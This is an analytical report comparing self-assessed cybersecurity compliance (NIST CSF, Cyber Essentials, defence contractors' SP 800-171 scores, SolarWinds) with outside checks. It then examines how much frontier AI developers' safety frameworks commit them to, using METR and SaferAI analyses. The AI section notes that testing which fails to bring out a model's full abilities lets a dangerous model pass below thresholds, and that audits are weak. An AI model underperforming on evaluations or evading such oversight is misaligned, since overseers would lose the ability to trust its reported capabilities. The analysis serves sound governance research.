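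A higher maturity score does not mean that attacks have fallen, because an organisation that adopts the CSF and then scores itself against it will almost certainly score higher, whether or not intruders find it harder to get in. Salas-Riega and colleagues list 16 studies under the reduction of cyberattacks but only 11 that compare organisations before and after adoption, and they acknowledge gaps in the empirical evidence.

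A yearly survey of healthcare organisations relates use of the CSF to the price of cyber insurance. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) reported that premiums grew by one-third less for organisations using the CSF as their primary security framework. If other organisations' premiums rose by 9 per cent, for example, theirs would have risen by 6. Almost six in ten of the 58 respondents used the CSF in this way, leaving about 24 for comparison, so steep increases at a few of those organisations could account for much of the difference.

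In the next round, *Healthcare Cybersecurity Benchmarking Study 2025* (Low and Walker, 2025) surveyed 69 healthcare organisations and insurers in late 2024. Those using the new version of the CSF as their primary framework again reported smaller increases. The organisations also rated how much of the framework they covered. Reported coverage was highest for responding to incidents and averaged just over 50 per cent for managing suppliers and keeping track of equipment. The published summary gives no indication that anyone checked these ratings against the organisations' systems.

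The sponsors, which have an interest in the subject, include the research firm KLAS, the AHA, several other industry bodies and Censinet, which sells risk-management services to healthcare organisations. Participants receive an individual plan for fixing their weaknesses, which is likely to attract organisations that already want to improve. The sample has not grown much. Censinet's *2026 Healthcare Cybersecurity & AI Benchmarking Study Executive Summary* (2026) covers 54 organisations.

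Even with a larger sample, premiums would be a poor measure of security, because an organisation can keep its premium down by buying less coverage. Insurers also know less about their customers than one might expect. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the insurers' association in Geneva, includes an analysis by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen. The analysis describes a study of contracts that a large American broker sold between 2019 and 2022, along with the broker's surveys of firms.

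In that study, a firm's rating of its own security helped predict whether it obtained insurance, but scores from outside companies that scan firms' systems did not, even though earlier research had found such scores useful for predicting incidents. The outside scores also had no meaningful effect on the premiums small firms paid. Insurers mostly protected themselves by capping how much they would cover. So a healthcare organisation with a well-presented framework might impress its insurer without being any harder to attack.

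### Questionnaires and insurance claims

Claims are better evidence than premiums because they show that something went wrong. Marsh McLennan, the parent company of a large insurance broker, asks firms hundreds of questions about their security when they seek cover. Its paper *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compared the answers with American insurance claims from November 2020 to November 2021, including cases in which a firm notified its insurer of a problem that caused no insured loss.

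For each safeguard, Marsh McLennan calculated what it calls signal strength:

signal strength = (chance of an incident among firms answering "no") ÷ (chance among firms answering "yes")

A value of 2 means that firms without the safeguard were twice as likely to have an incident. The highest value, 5.58, was for software that enforces approved settings on computers and restores them if they change. The manufacturer in the earlier example lacked something close to this. The next highest was 2.92, for software that controls who has administrator rights on individual machines. Advanced protection for laptops and other devices had a value of 2.23, and yearly tests with fake phishing emails had a value of 1.76.

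The figure of 5.58 is less reliable than it looks, because 96 per cent of firms said they had the safeguard. If 1,000 firms had answered, only 40 would have said no, and a few incidents among them would shift the ratio substantially. Those 40 would also be unusual, probably with many other weaknesses. Marsh McLennan examined each safeguard without adjusting for the others, and warns that firms tend to have several of them together.

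The results for software updates show the problem. Aiming to fix high-severity flaws within a week had a signal strength of 2.19, compared with 1.57 for critical flaws, which are more dangerous. It would be strange if fixing the less dangerous flaws did more good. Only 24 per cent of firms aimed to fix high-severity flaws that fast, compared with 53 per cent for critical ones, so the firms that did were probably the best-run. Both measures are also based on firms' targets, not on how quickly they made the fixes.

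Another odd result was that firms requiring multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code) for administrator accounts had more incidents than firms that did not, with a signal strength of 0.85. Marsh McLennan treats this as no discernible effect. Firms that required it for administrators, all remote logins and their most sensitive data did better, with a combined signal strength of 1.44. This suggests that partial use gives little protection, though firms that require it in all three areas are also likely to be more careful in general.

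Despite these weaknesses, the study suggests that the questionnaires contain some information. Firms had a reason to exaggerate, since they could lose their cover if they lacked safeguards. But their answers were still related to claims, which would not have happened if weak firms had answered "yes" as readily as strong ones. False answers would generally make a useful safeguard look less useful than it is, because they put badly protected firms in the "yes" group. A general score could still be much less informative than an answer about one specific practice.

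Marsh's later figures are smaller. In *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), the company reported that firms which regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to have a material incident. Each increase of 25 percentage points in the share of computers with software to detect and respond to attacks was associated with a 10 per cent lower likelihood of a breach. Firms using login methods that resist phishing were 9 per cent less likely to have a breach than those using other forms of multifactor authentication.

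The result for rehearsals needs explaining, because a rehearsal prepares a firm to respond after an attacker gets in rather than to keep attackers out. Marsh suggests that planning leads firms to improve their other safeguards. It seems at least as likely that firms which hold rehearsals were already taking security seriously. Marsh sells insurance and advice on cyber risk, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the first explanation, and its correlations are consistent with both.

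Insurance may have caused some of the improvements that firms credit to a framework. Pain and Romanosky cite a 2024 survey by Sophos, a seller of security products, in which 76 per cent of companies had increased their security spending in order to apply for cyber insurance.

### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a certificate backed by the British government that covers five areas of basic technical protection. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes two levels. At the basic level, an organisation completes a self-assessment, which is then verified. For Cyber Essentials Plus, independent testers also examine a sample of its systems. Even the basic level involves more outside checking than the CSF.

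On the tenth anniversary of Cyber Essentials in 2024, the UK government announced that organisations certified under the scheme were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones. The minister responsible, Feryal Clark, presented this as proof that the scheme works.

The 92 per cent figure does not prove that certification works. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1 per cent, held a certificate. Those few may differ from the rest in size, line of business and concern about security, and the figure on its own does not adjust for this. It amounts to a ratio of 12.5 to 1, more than double the largest that Marsh McLennan found for any single safeguard. Five kinds of protection together could do more than one, but we would also expect a gap this large if unusually careful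 organisations were the ones applying.

The government has also described the figure in more than one way. The minister compared organisations' likelihood of making a claim, whereas the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in its guidance on the scheme, refers to 92 per cent fewer claims from organisations with the controls in place. These measures differ because an organisation can make several claims, and can have the controls without a certificate. Alongside the figure, the NCSC reports users' opinions, including that 88 per cent believe the scheme improved their understanding of cyber risks. These opinions come from organisations that chose to take part.

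DSIT commissioned an independent evaluation of the scheme's impact, published on the day of the minister's speech. The government therefore paid for an assessment of a policy it was promoting. This is common and doesn't make the findings wrong.

Comparing the two levels of certificate would be more informative than comparing certified organisations with everyone else. Organisations at both levels cared enough to apply and worked to the same five areas of protection, so they would differ mainly in the hands-on testing. If organisations with Cyber Essentials Plus made fewer claims than those of the same size and type with the basic certificate, that would be some evidence that testing helps, although the most confident organisations may be the ones that volunteer for it. The 92 per cent figure does not separate the two levels.

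## Self-assessed security scores compared with outside checks

US defence contractors provide the most direct test of whether organisations rate their own security accurately. Since late 2020 they have had to score themselves against a fixed list of requirements and send the result to the Pentagon. In a few cases an outside assessor later scored the same company on the same scale, so the two scores can be compared directly.

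The list is NIST SP 800-171, which applies to contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information, such as technical data with a military use. Unlike the CSF, it is required by contract. Contractors had to put its 110 requirements in place by the end of 2017, and a clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires them to give government assessors access to their facilities, systems and staff.

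This difference could make contractors' scores either more or less accurate than those in CSF profiles. A contractor that misreports its security can face a fraud case, so it has more reason than a voluntary CSF user to do the work and score it honestly. But a low score might also lose it business, while a firm that gives itself a low score in a private CSF profile loses nothing. Contractors' errors are therefore a poor guide to the size of errors in CSF profiles. They are better evidence of how reliable self-assessment can be when the questions are specific and a false answer is risky.

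### How the score works

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces the Pentagon's scoring method. Every contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it does not meet:

score = 110 − (sum of the weights of all unmet requirements)

Forty-four requirements are worth up to five points each, because failing to meet them could let an attacker do serious damage or steal a lot of data. Fourteen with a narrower effect are worth three points each, and 51 are worth one. These points add up to 220 + 42 + 51 = 313, so a contractor that meets none of the requirements scores 110 − 313 = −203. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because an assessor cannot produce a score without it.

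The scale is easy to misread because a contractor could score zero while meeting 88 of the 110 requirements, if the 22 it failed were worth five points each. A contractor that failed all 51 one-point requirements but met the rest would score 59.

The method gives almost no credit for partial work. The manufacturer in the earlier example, which had approved computer settings but enforced them inconsistently, would lose all five points for enforcement. Multifactor authentication is one of two requirements that can earn partial credit: a contractor that requires it only for administrators and people logging in remotely loses three points instead of five. Assessors must still use some judgment, because a requirement can count as met despite a temporary fault or an isolated exception, such as a specialised laboratory machine. Two honest assessors might therefore differ by several points, but they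 are unlikely to differ by 200.

The Pentagon assigns each score a confidence level based on who produced it. A contractor's self-assessment, called a Basic assessment, gets "Low" confidence. In a Medium assessment, Pentagon staff read the contractor's security plan and look for descriptions that do not properly address the requirements. In a High assessment, they also examine evidence that the safeguards work, such as recent network scans or a demonstration of the login system. Only the High assessment resembles the check that the manufacturer's servers needed.

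### What the inspector general found

The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, examined contractors' networks before the scoring rule existed. The Secretary of Defense had requested the audit, published as *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, without statistical sampling. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the contractor held no sensitive information, or it kept that information only on government systems. They assessed the other nine, plus one company whose weaknesses they had reported in 2018. One of the ten turned out to use government equipment, so the findings on safeguards cover nine companies.

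All nine had contracts that required SP 800-171, and none of them fully used multifactor authentication at first. Two fixed this during the audit.

The auditors also tested whether companies repaired known flaws. At seven companies, they compared two scans of the same network taken weeks or months apart. Only one of the seven followed its own rules for repairs. At Contractor G, 432 of the 638 flaws found in July 2018 were still there in September. Of these, 37 were critical and 333 were high severity, including a Microsoft flaw identified in December 2015. An official at the company said that keeping a full list of unrepaired flaws would take too much effort. Contractor J's policy gave it 48 hours to repair serious flaws, but five remained on its network from August to December.

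Three years later the same office published its DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), which covered ten academic and research contractors. The main weaknesses that appear in both audits are these:

| Weakness | 2019 audit (9 companies) | 2022 audit (10 contractors) |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication missing or incomplete | 7 | 4 |
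| Known flaws not found or not repaired in time | 8 | 3 |
| Sensitive data unprotected on USB sticks and other removable media | 6 | 5 |
| Network or user activity not properly monitored | 3 | 1 |
| Weak physical security | 2 | 2 |

The auditors picked a different kind of contractor in 2022, so the lower numbers that year are not evidence of progress. The auditors also found two contractors that year that did not encrypt sensitive data on workstations, four that left unused accounts open, and one with no plan for responding to an attack.

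The 2022 audit is more useful for judging self-assessment because all ten contractors had scored themselves and the Pentagon had verified only two of the scores. The public version redacts the scores but shows that five contractors had scored above some level and that the auditors found problems at all five. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that relying on a contractor's self-assessment "is not an effective method" for determining compliance.

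That conclusion is reasonable, but the findings do not show that the scores were far too high. A contractor that lacks a single five-point safeguard can truthfully report 105. Three of the five high scorers had only one of the eight weaknesses the auditors listed. For two of those three, the weakness was removable media, where the requirement was in dispute. The inspector general of the Naval Sea Systems Command, which oversaw some of the contracts, argued that SP 800-171 does not require technical controls on such devices if a company protects them in other ways. The auditors replied that a technical control stops someone who ignores a policy, which only sets expectations.

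Contractor F, another of the five high scorers, had four of the eight weaknesses, and its lapses are harder to excuse. It had switched off its firewall's logs and alerts because the project had few users and the administrator trusted them. It ran only quick virus scans, at irregular intervals, and the last one was 30 days before the auditors' visit. The administrator said a full weekly scan was impossible because the computers shut down outside working hours to save money. After the visit, Contractor F scheduled daily full scans and turned on alerts for unusual activity.

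The Pentagon had not noticed these problems earlier because it was not looking for them. In 2019 the auditors found that contracting offices had no process for checking a company's security before or after awarding a contract, and did not always know which contractors held sensitive information. By 2022 the officials had a written method for checking security and the authority to use it, but an Army contracting officer told the auditors that he was unaware of any requirement to verify security controls. A Navy representative who dealt with four of the ten contractors met them only to confirm that they had policies in place. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the Pentagon created its certification programme, CMMC, in response to the 2019 findings.

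Outside checks did not always lead to quick fixes either. The auditors reported in May 2017 that Contractor H used only passwords to protect its network. In November 2018 it still had not finished installing multifactor authentication, because staff had to set up each of its 200 workstations by hand. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) covers five audits of 29 contractors. Of the 116 recommendations in those audits, 24 were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

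### MORSECORP and LOGZONE

Unlike the audits, two legal settlements allow a company's own score to be compared with an outsider's. Both arose under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Private individuals can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

| | MORSECORP | LOGZONE |
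|---|---|---|
| Company's own score | 104 (January 2021) | 110 (October 2021) |
| Outside score | −142 (July 2022) | −170 (February 2024) |
| Difference | 246 points | 280 points |
| Points lost in the outside assessment, out of 313 | 252 | 280 |
| Outside assessor | Consultant hired by the company | Pentagon assessment centre |

MORSECORP, an Army and Air Force contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a security score to the Pentagon that was six points below the maximum. Its consultant found that it had fully implemented about 22 per cent of the 110 requirements, or roughly 24. The company admitted these facts in the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025).

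MORSECORP's security is very unlikely to have collapsed in the eighteen months between the two scores. The company admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any point from January 2018 to February 2023. Until the day it posted its score of 104, it lacked a consolidated written security plan for each of its systems.

The consultant proposed 72 plans for fixing the gaps. Of these, 28 concerned only documentation, so some of the missing points may have been for safeguards that MORSECORP had in place but had not written down. The other 44 plans involved technical work: 13 concerned only technology, and 31 concerned both technology and documentation.

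MORSECORP learned of its outside score of −142 in July 2022 but left its own score of 104 in the Pentagon's system for almost 11 months. A whistleblower, Kevin Berich, sued in January 2023, and the government served a subpoena in March. The company did not correct its score until three months after the subpoena, according to *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts). *For Better or MORSE* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) describes the case as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after receiving a lower one from an outsider.

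Third parties put the corrected score at 57, then 82 in October 2023 and a perfect 110 in May 2024. If these scores are accurate, MORSECORP improved by 252 points in less than two years. It was evidently able to meet the requirements, and its contracts had obliged it to do so since the start of 2018. The consultant's report, the lawsuit and the subpoena came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, but the self-assessment had produced no comparable change.

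LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company, reported a perfect score while working on two Navy contracts. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, signed in June 2026, records that the Pentagon's assessment centre later gave it −170. LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, about three-quarters of the $682,193 it had received under the contracts, without admitting liability. The Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that the claims are "allegations only", so the case does not establish that LOGZONE knew its score was false.

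The −170 also came from a Medium assessment, in which the assessors mainly read documents. A company with decent safeguards could do poorly because its security plan was badly written, while one with an excellent plan could do well even if nobody followed it. The result is therefore strong evidence that LOGZONE could not support a score of 110 with its documents, but weaker evidence about the actual safeguards on its network.

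*Not So Perfect* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that neither the agreement nor the press release mentions a whistleblower, and infers that the gap between the scores probably prompted the investigation. (The firm says the two scores were less than four months apart, but the dates in the agreement are more than two years apart.) If the inference is right, a routine government check was enough to expose a perfect score that had stood since 2021.

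### How typical such gaps are

We cannot infer the average contractor's error from the MORSECORP and LOGZONE cases, because whistleblowers and prosecutors have little reason to pursue a score that is only ten points too high. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 contractors overrate themselves by 20 points and the other 50 by 250. The average error would be about 32 points and the median 20, but nearly all settled cases would involve errors of around 250.

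The inspector general's samples are less skewed, since the auditors did not look for suspected fraud in the two audits above. But the samples are small, and the auditors focused on safeguards they considered critical instead of scoring all 110 requirements.

Surveys reach more companies, but they also rely on the companies' own answers. CyberSheath's *2026 State of The Defense Industrial Base* (2026) covers 302 contractors surveyed by Merrill Research. CyberSheath helps contractors comply with the Pentagon's rules, so it benefits if they worry about their scores. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, the companies had annual revenues between $500,000 and $1 million, which would leave out large weapons manufacturers.

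The average self-assessed score in this survey series was −25 in 2022, −12 in 2024, +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026. In 2026, contractors therefore admitted to lacking, on average, 59 points' worth of safeguards. Most are evidently not claiming perfect scores as LOGZONE did, since the average would then be close to the maximum of 110.

As contractors' scores rose, the share who were highly confident that their scores were accurate fell from 94 per cent in 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025 and 65 per cent in 2026.

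Contractors may have become less confident because they know they have been inflating their scores, or because they have learned what an assessor would ask for. A company that has never tried to prove its claims can easily be confident in them, and settlements such as MORSECORP's gave contractors a reason to check theirs. The second explanation fits the earlier results better. In the 2024 survey, when confidence was at 94 per cent, Defense and Munitions reported that 75 per cent of contractors claimed to be compliant on the basis of a self-assessment, although only 21 per cent had adopted multifactor authentication, which SP 800-171 requires. By 2026, 63 per cent said they had adopted it, so confidence appears to have been higher when fewer contractors met this requirement.

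The fall in confidence may also depend on who surveys the contractors and how they ask. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described another 2026 report in which 96 per cent of contractors were confident that their score would hold up under review, though only 60 per cent of them had a current score on file. CyberSheath's figure counts only those who were "extremely or very confident", so part of the difference may be that the other report included contractors who were less confident than that.

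Outside reviews probably give the best indication of ordinary performance in the CyberSheath survey. Among companies that had undergone one, 63 per cent passed at the first attempt. These companies had presumably prepared, and many would not have paid for a review they expected to fail, so a failure rate of over a third suggests that even careful contractors often misjudge their readiness. The survey result does not show how many points they fell short by. There will not be many more such results soon, because the Pentagon suspended the phase of CMMC that would have made outside reviews compulsory. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* notes that self-reporting is the only part of the programme now in force.

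The 2018 review that found most federal agencies at risk does not show how the agencies had rated themselves, so it cannot be used to measure overrating as the contractors' scores can. Agencies might otherwise be a closer match than contractors, because they have to use the CSF itself.

### SolarWinds and the claim to follow the CSF

The best-known dispute over a company's use of the CSF itself involved SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes software for managing computer networks. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in updates to one of the company's products. SolarWinds said in a security statement on its website that it followed the CSF.

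The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In its complaint, the SEC contrasted the website statement with internal presentations and assessments that described serious weaknesses, including poor control over access to critical systems. The SEC argued that investors had been given a different account of the company's security from the one its managers were reading.

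SolarWinds replied that following the CSF means using it to evaluate and improve security, not reaching a particular score. NIST's texts set no passing grade, which supports the company's reading. A firm that rates itself 1 out of 5 on every outcome and writes a plan to improve is using the CSF as NIST intended. The internal assessments can even count in the company's favour, since a firm ignoring the framework would not have graded itself. SolarWinds also accused the SEC of confusing the CSF with SP 800-53, a much longer NIST catalogue of controls that the company had used for one of the assessments.

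In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim over the security statement continue. He found it plausible that the statement had misled investors about passwords and access controls. The statement made specific claims about what the company did in both areas, which a court could compare with the evidence. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was false.

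The ruling suggests that a general claim to follow a framework commits a company to very little, but that a company can be sued over a specific statement, such as one about its passwords. Likewise, a frontier developer's statement that it follows its own safety framework can be checked only where that framework contains definite commitments.

### Forms of checkbox compliance

Contractors in these records met requirements on paper in several different ways, and not all of them involved lying.

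Some contractors treated planned safeguards as if they were already in place, which the rules partly encouraged. According to the inspector general's 2023 summary, a contractor could comply with SP 800-171 by implementing each requirement or by developing a plan to implement it. But a plan earns no points under the scoring method, so if a company has completed 75 per cent of its rollout of multifactor authentication and has a plan for the rest, the requirement counts as unmet. A contractor could therefore call itself compliant in good faith and have a score far below zero. This may explain why three-quarters of contractors claimed compliance in 2024 while their average score was −12. CSF profiles can also list unfinished work, so companies using them could treat plans as safeguards in the same way.

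Scores also went out of date. A Basic assessment normally remains valid for three years. In that time a company can replace its systems or lose its security staff, so a score that was honest when reported can become misleading. A company can also learn, as MORSECORP did, that its score was wrong from the start. A frontier developer's safety evaluation goes out of date sooner, because the developer may give the model new tools or release a stronger one within months.

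Other companies applied a safeguard to only part of what it was supposed to cover. After auditors criticised Contractor H for having no software to record activity on its network, it installed some but connected only 18 of its more than 200 devices, citing a shortage of storage space. Contractor E in the 2019 audit controlled the use of USB sticks but not of CDs and DVDs. MORSECORP used an outside company to host its email for more than four years without ensuring that the host met the required security standard. Each company could truthfully say that it had some of the safeguard, and a yes-or-no questionnaire would probably not have revealed what was missing.

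The most common problem was that written rules did not govern what people did. In 2019, auditors compared scans from seven companies and found that six had broken their own rules or routines for repairing flaws. Contractor B in the 2022 audit told its staff to encrypt sensitive files on removable media but had no way to ensure that they did. Contractor D in the 2019 audit had a tool that could report system activity but did not use it, and its administrator gave no reason. These cases are the closest in these records to the symbolic adoption that researchers tried to infer from hospitals' breach statistics. The auditors observed it directly by comparing scans, inspecting settings and asking administrators to show them how the systems worked. One Navy representative asked only whether contractors had policies, a check that nearly all of them would have passed.

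## What frontier safety frameworks commit developers to on paper

Like that Navy representative, most people who assess frontier AI developers can read a company's policy but cannot inspect its systems. A careful reading can still show how much the developer has promised and whether an outsider could tell if it broke that promise.

### Who has published a framework

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government said each company would publish a safety framework if it had not already done so. According to the text reproduced in the post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised to take advice on these thresholds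 from trusted parties, such as their home governments, and to explain how they had chosen them.

METR, a research non-profit that studies what AI models can do, compared three policies in August 2024. By March 2025 it counted twelve. All nine developers added had signed the Seoul pledge, so the pledge probably accounts for part of the rise. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still lists the same twelve developers.

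Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by then, and twelve of the twenty signatories had kept this part of the promise. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither among the twelve.

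The most recent check is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. It reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and recommends that Mistral publish a full one. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the pledge, also had no published framework.

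This count is much more reliable than anything GAO could get for CSF adoption, because the list of signatories is short and the documents are public. But "framework" is almost as loose a term as "adoption" was. OpenAI's framework counts the same as one from Cohere, a Canadian developer, that covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs but leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI on the grounds that research on them is immature.

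### What the twelve have in common

METR looked for nine elements in each policy. All twelve developers describe safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it.

Agreement is weaker on the parts that could stop a release. Nine developers set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. The three without capability thresholds are Cohere, the Korean internet company Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA. They may still have kept the Seoul pledge, which refers to thresholds of risk and not specifically of capability. Only seven policies, the fewest for any element, state an intention to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities. Without such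 testing, a developer can honestly report that a dangerous model stayed below its threshold.

METR records only whether an element is there. A vague paragraph about when to run tests therefore counts as much as a fixed timetable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a broad review of research on advanced AI, cites both METR's survey and a stricter study by SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. Because it draws on both, it is better treated as a summary of such analyses than as a third independent analysis.

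### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI scored each of the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them through safeguards and monitoring, and governance. A score of 0 per cent means the developer does not mention the matter, 50 per cent means it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100 per cent means nothing could be improved.

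One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a developer will put work on hold if it cannot make a dangerous model safe enough. Amazon writes that when a model reaches one of its thresholds, "we will not deploy the model until we have implemented appropriate safeguards." SaferAI found this promise several times in Amazon's text, but no promise to pause development. It was also unclear whether "deploy" included use inside Amazon, since one passage refers only to models being "publicly deployed". SaferAI gave Amazon 25 per cent on this criterion.

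That criterion makes up 20 per cent of its group, the group makes up 65 per cent of the dimension on analysis and evaluation, and the dimension makes up a quarter of the total. Amazon's promise therefore adds

25 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.8 percentage points

to its overall score of 18 per cent. With full marks it would have added about 3.3.

| Dimension | Median | Highest developer | Peer ceiling |
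|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a hypothetical developer would get by copying the best-scoring text from its peers on every criterion. It is 54 per cent, three times the median, which suggests that most developers could write much stronger frameworks using commitments their peers have already published. The score does not show that one company could carry out all those commitments. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as leading in capability scored highest. SaferAI notes that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to keep them.

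The totals range from 34 per cent for Anthropic and 33 for OpenAI down to 8 for Cohere. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 per cent. SaferAI discloses that it had helped write G42's framework.

One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed disagreements until few remained. This process should make the scores consistent with one another, but it doesn't show that a separate team would reach the same ones.

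Some individual scores are debatable. Amazon says that it runs evaluations "on an ongoing basis" and repeats them before major updates. METR counts Amazon among the nine developers that address the timing of evaluations, while SaferAI gives it 0 per cent for evaluation frequency because Amazon names no interval. On SaferAI's own scale, 10 per cent seems more accurate. That change would move Amazon's total by only about an eighth of a point, so a single disputed score hardly matters. But a generally harsher or more lenient scorer would shift every total, so the ranking is more reliable than the totals themselves.

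Even the ranking is close in places. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind, but other raters put DeepMind ahead, partly because they also look at research and at reports on particular models.

### Who decides, and how much risk is too much

SaferAI's most important finding is probably that developers keep discretion at the moments when a framework ought to bind them. OpenAI writes in its policy that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made the final decision. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable".

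SaferAI says it marks such wording down, but its scores don't always reflect this. xAI's sentence earned 50 per cent on the same criterion where Amazon's "we will not deploy" earned 25 per cent. xAI's sentence is broader, since it includes the possibility of shutting a system down. But an outsider could tell if Amazon broke its promise, at least for a public release, whereas xAI has said only what it may do, so there is hardly ever a breach to detect.

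Some developers also tie their limits to what competitors do. Anthropic's text allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival developed equally dangerous abilities with weaker protections because, by its reasoning, Anthropic's own model would then add little to the total risk. The company would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If two developers finished equally dangerous models in the same month, each could truthfully say that its own model was not unique, and under a rule like Meta's neither would have to stop.

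A second gap concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. As an example of a measurable tolerance, SaferAI gives a less than 1 per cent chance per year of economic damage above $500 million. No developer publishes anything like this. Several do set a threshold for severity. xAI mentions more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI mentions the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Neither gives a probability, so a company that accepted a one in ten chance of such an event could use the same wording as one that accepted a one in a million chance.

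The Seoul signatories had promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, but SaferAI found almost no such explanations. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes the company as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons risks. Anthropic keeps a more specific list of worrying capabilities but shares it only with selected organisations, so some of the missing precision may exist but not be public. There are reasons not to publish a list of the weapon-making steps that a model can help with.

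Safeguards are just as hard to measure from the texts. No developer commits to a figure such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI comes closest to a measurable limit, but for AI self-improvement rather than safeguards. One of its thresholds is met if a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. This would be observable, though people could still disagree about what counts as a generation.

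### Revisions and audits

Two developers revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working, and both weakened some commitments without giving reasons. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that would review decisions, while the revised one refers to an "appropriate governance function". The earlier framework also gave a doubling of the pace as an example in a threshold for models that speed up AI research, but the revised one mentions only substantial acceleration.

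SaferAI accepts that a company may tighten its practice while simplifying its public text. DeepMind's revisions also broadened its framework in some respects. The Future of Life Institute credits them with adding manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and models used only inside the company. But when a company doesn't explain a change, readers cannot tell whether it learned something or dropped a limit that had become inconvenient. Companies can avoid this problem by explaining their changes, as Anthropic did at length when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

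Few developers commit to having anyone check whether staff follow their framework. Seven of the twelve score 0 per cent on internal audit. Microsoft scores highest, at 50 per cent, because its framework falls under the company's general audit procedures. Only Anthropic has an executive whose main job is clearly to oversee the policy. G42 and Anthropic promise roughly yearly outside reviews, but Anthropic limits its review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that staff had written a report on a model's safeguards without checking whether the safeguards worked. All twelve developers score zero for commitments to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

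### What a score for a document measures

SaferAI concedes that its scores may be a poor measure of practice. A careless company with a long policy could score higher than a careful one with a short policy. The criteria also measure whether a developer describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set so high that no model reaches it in time.

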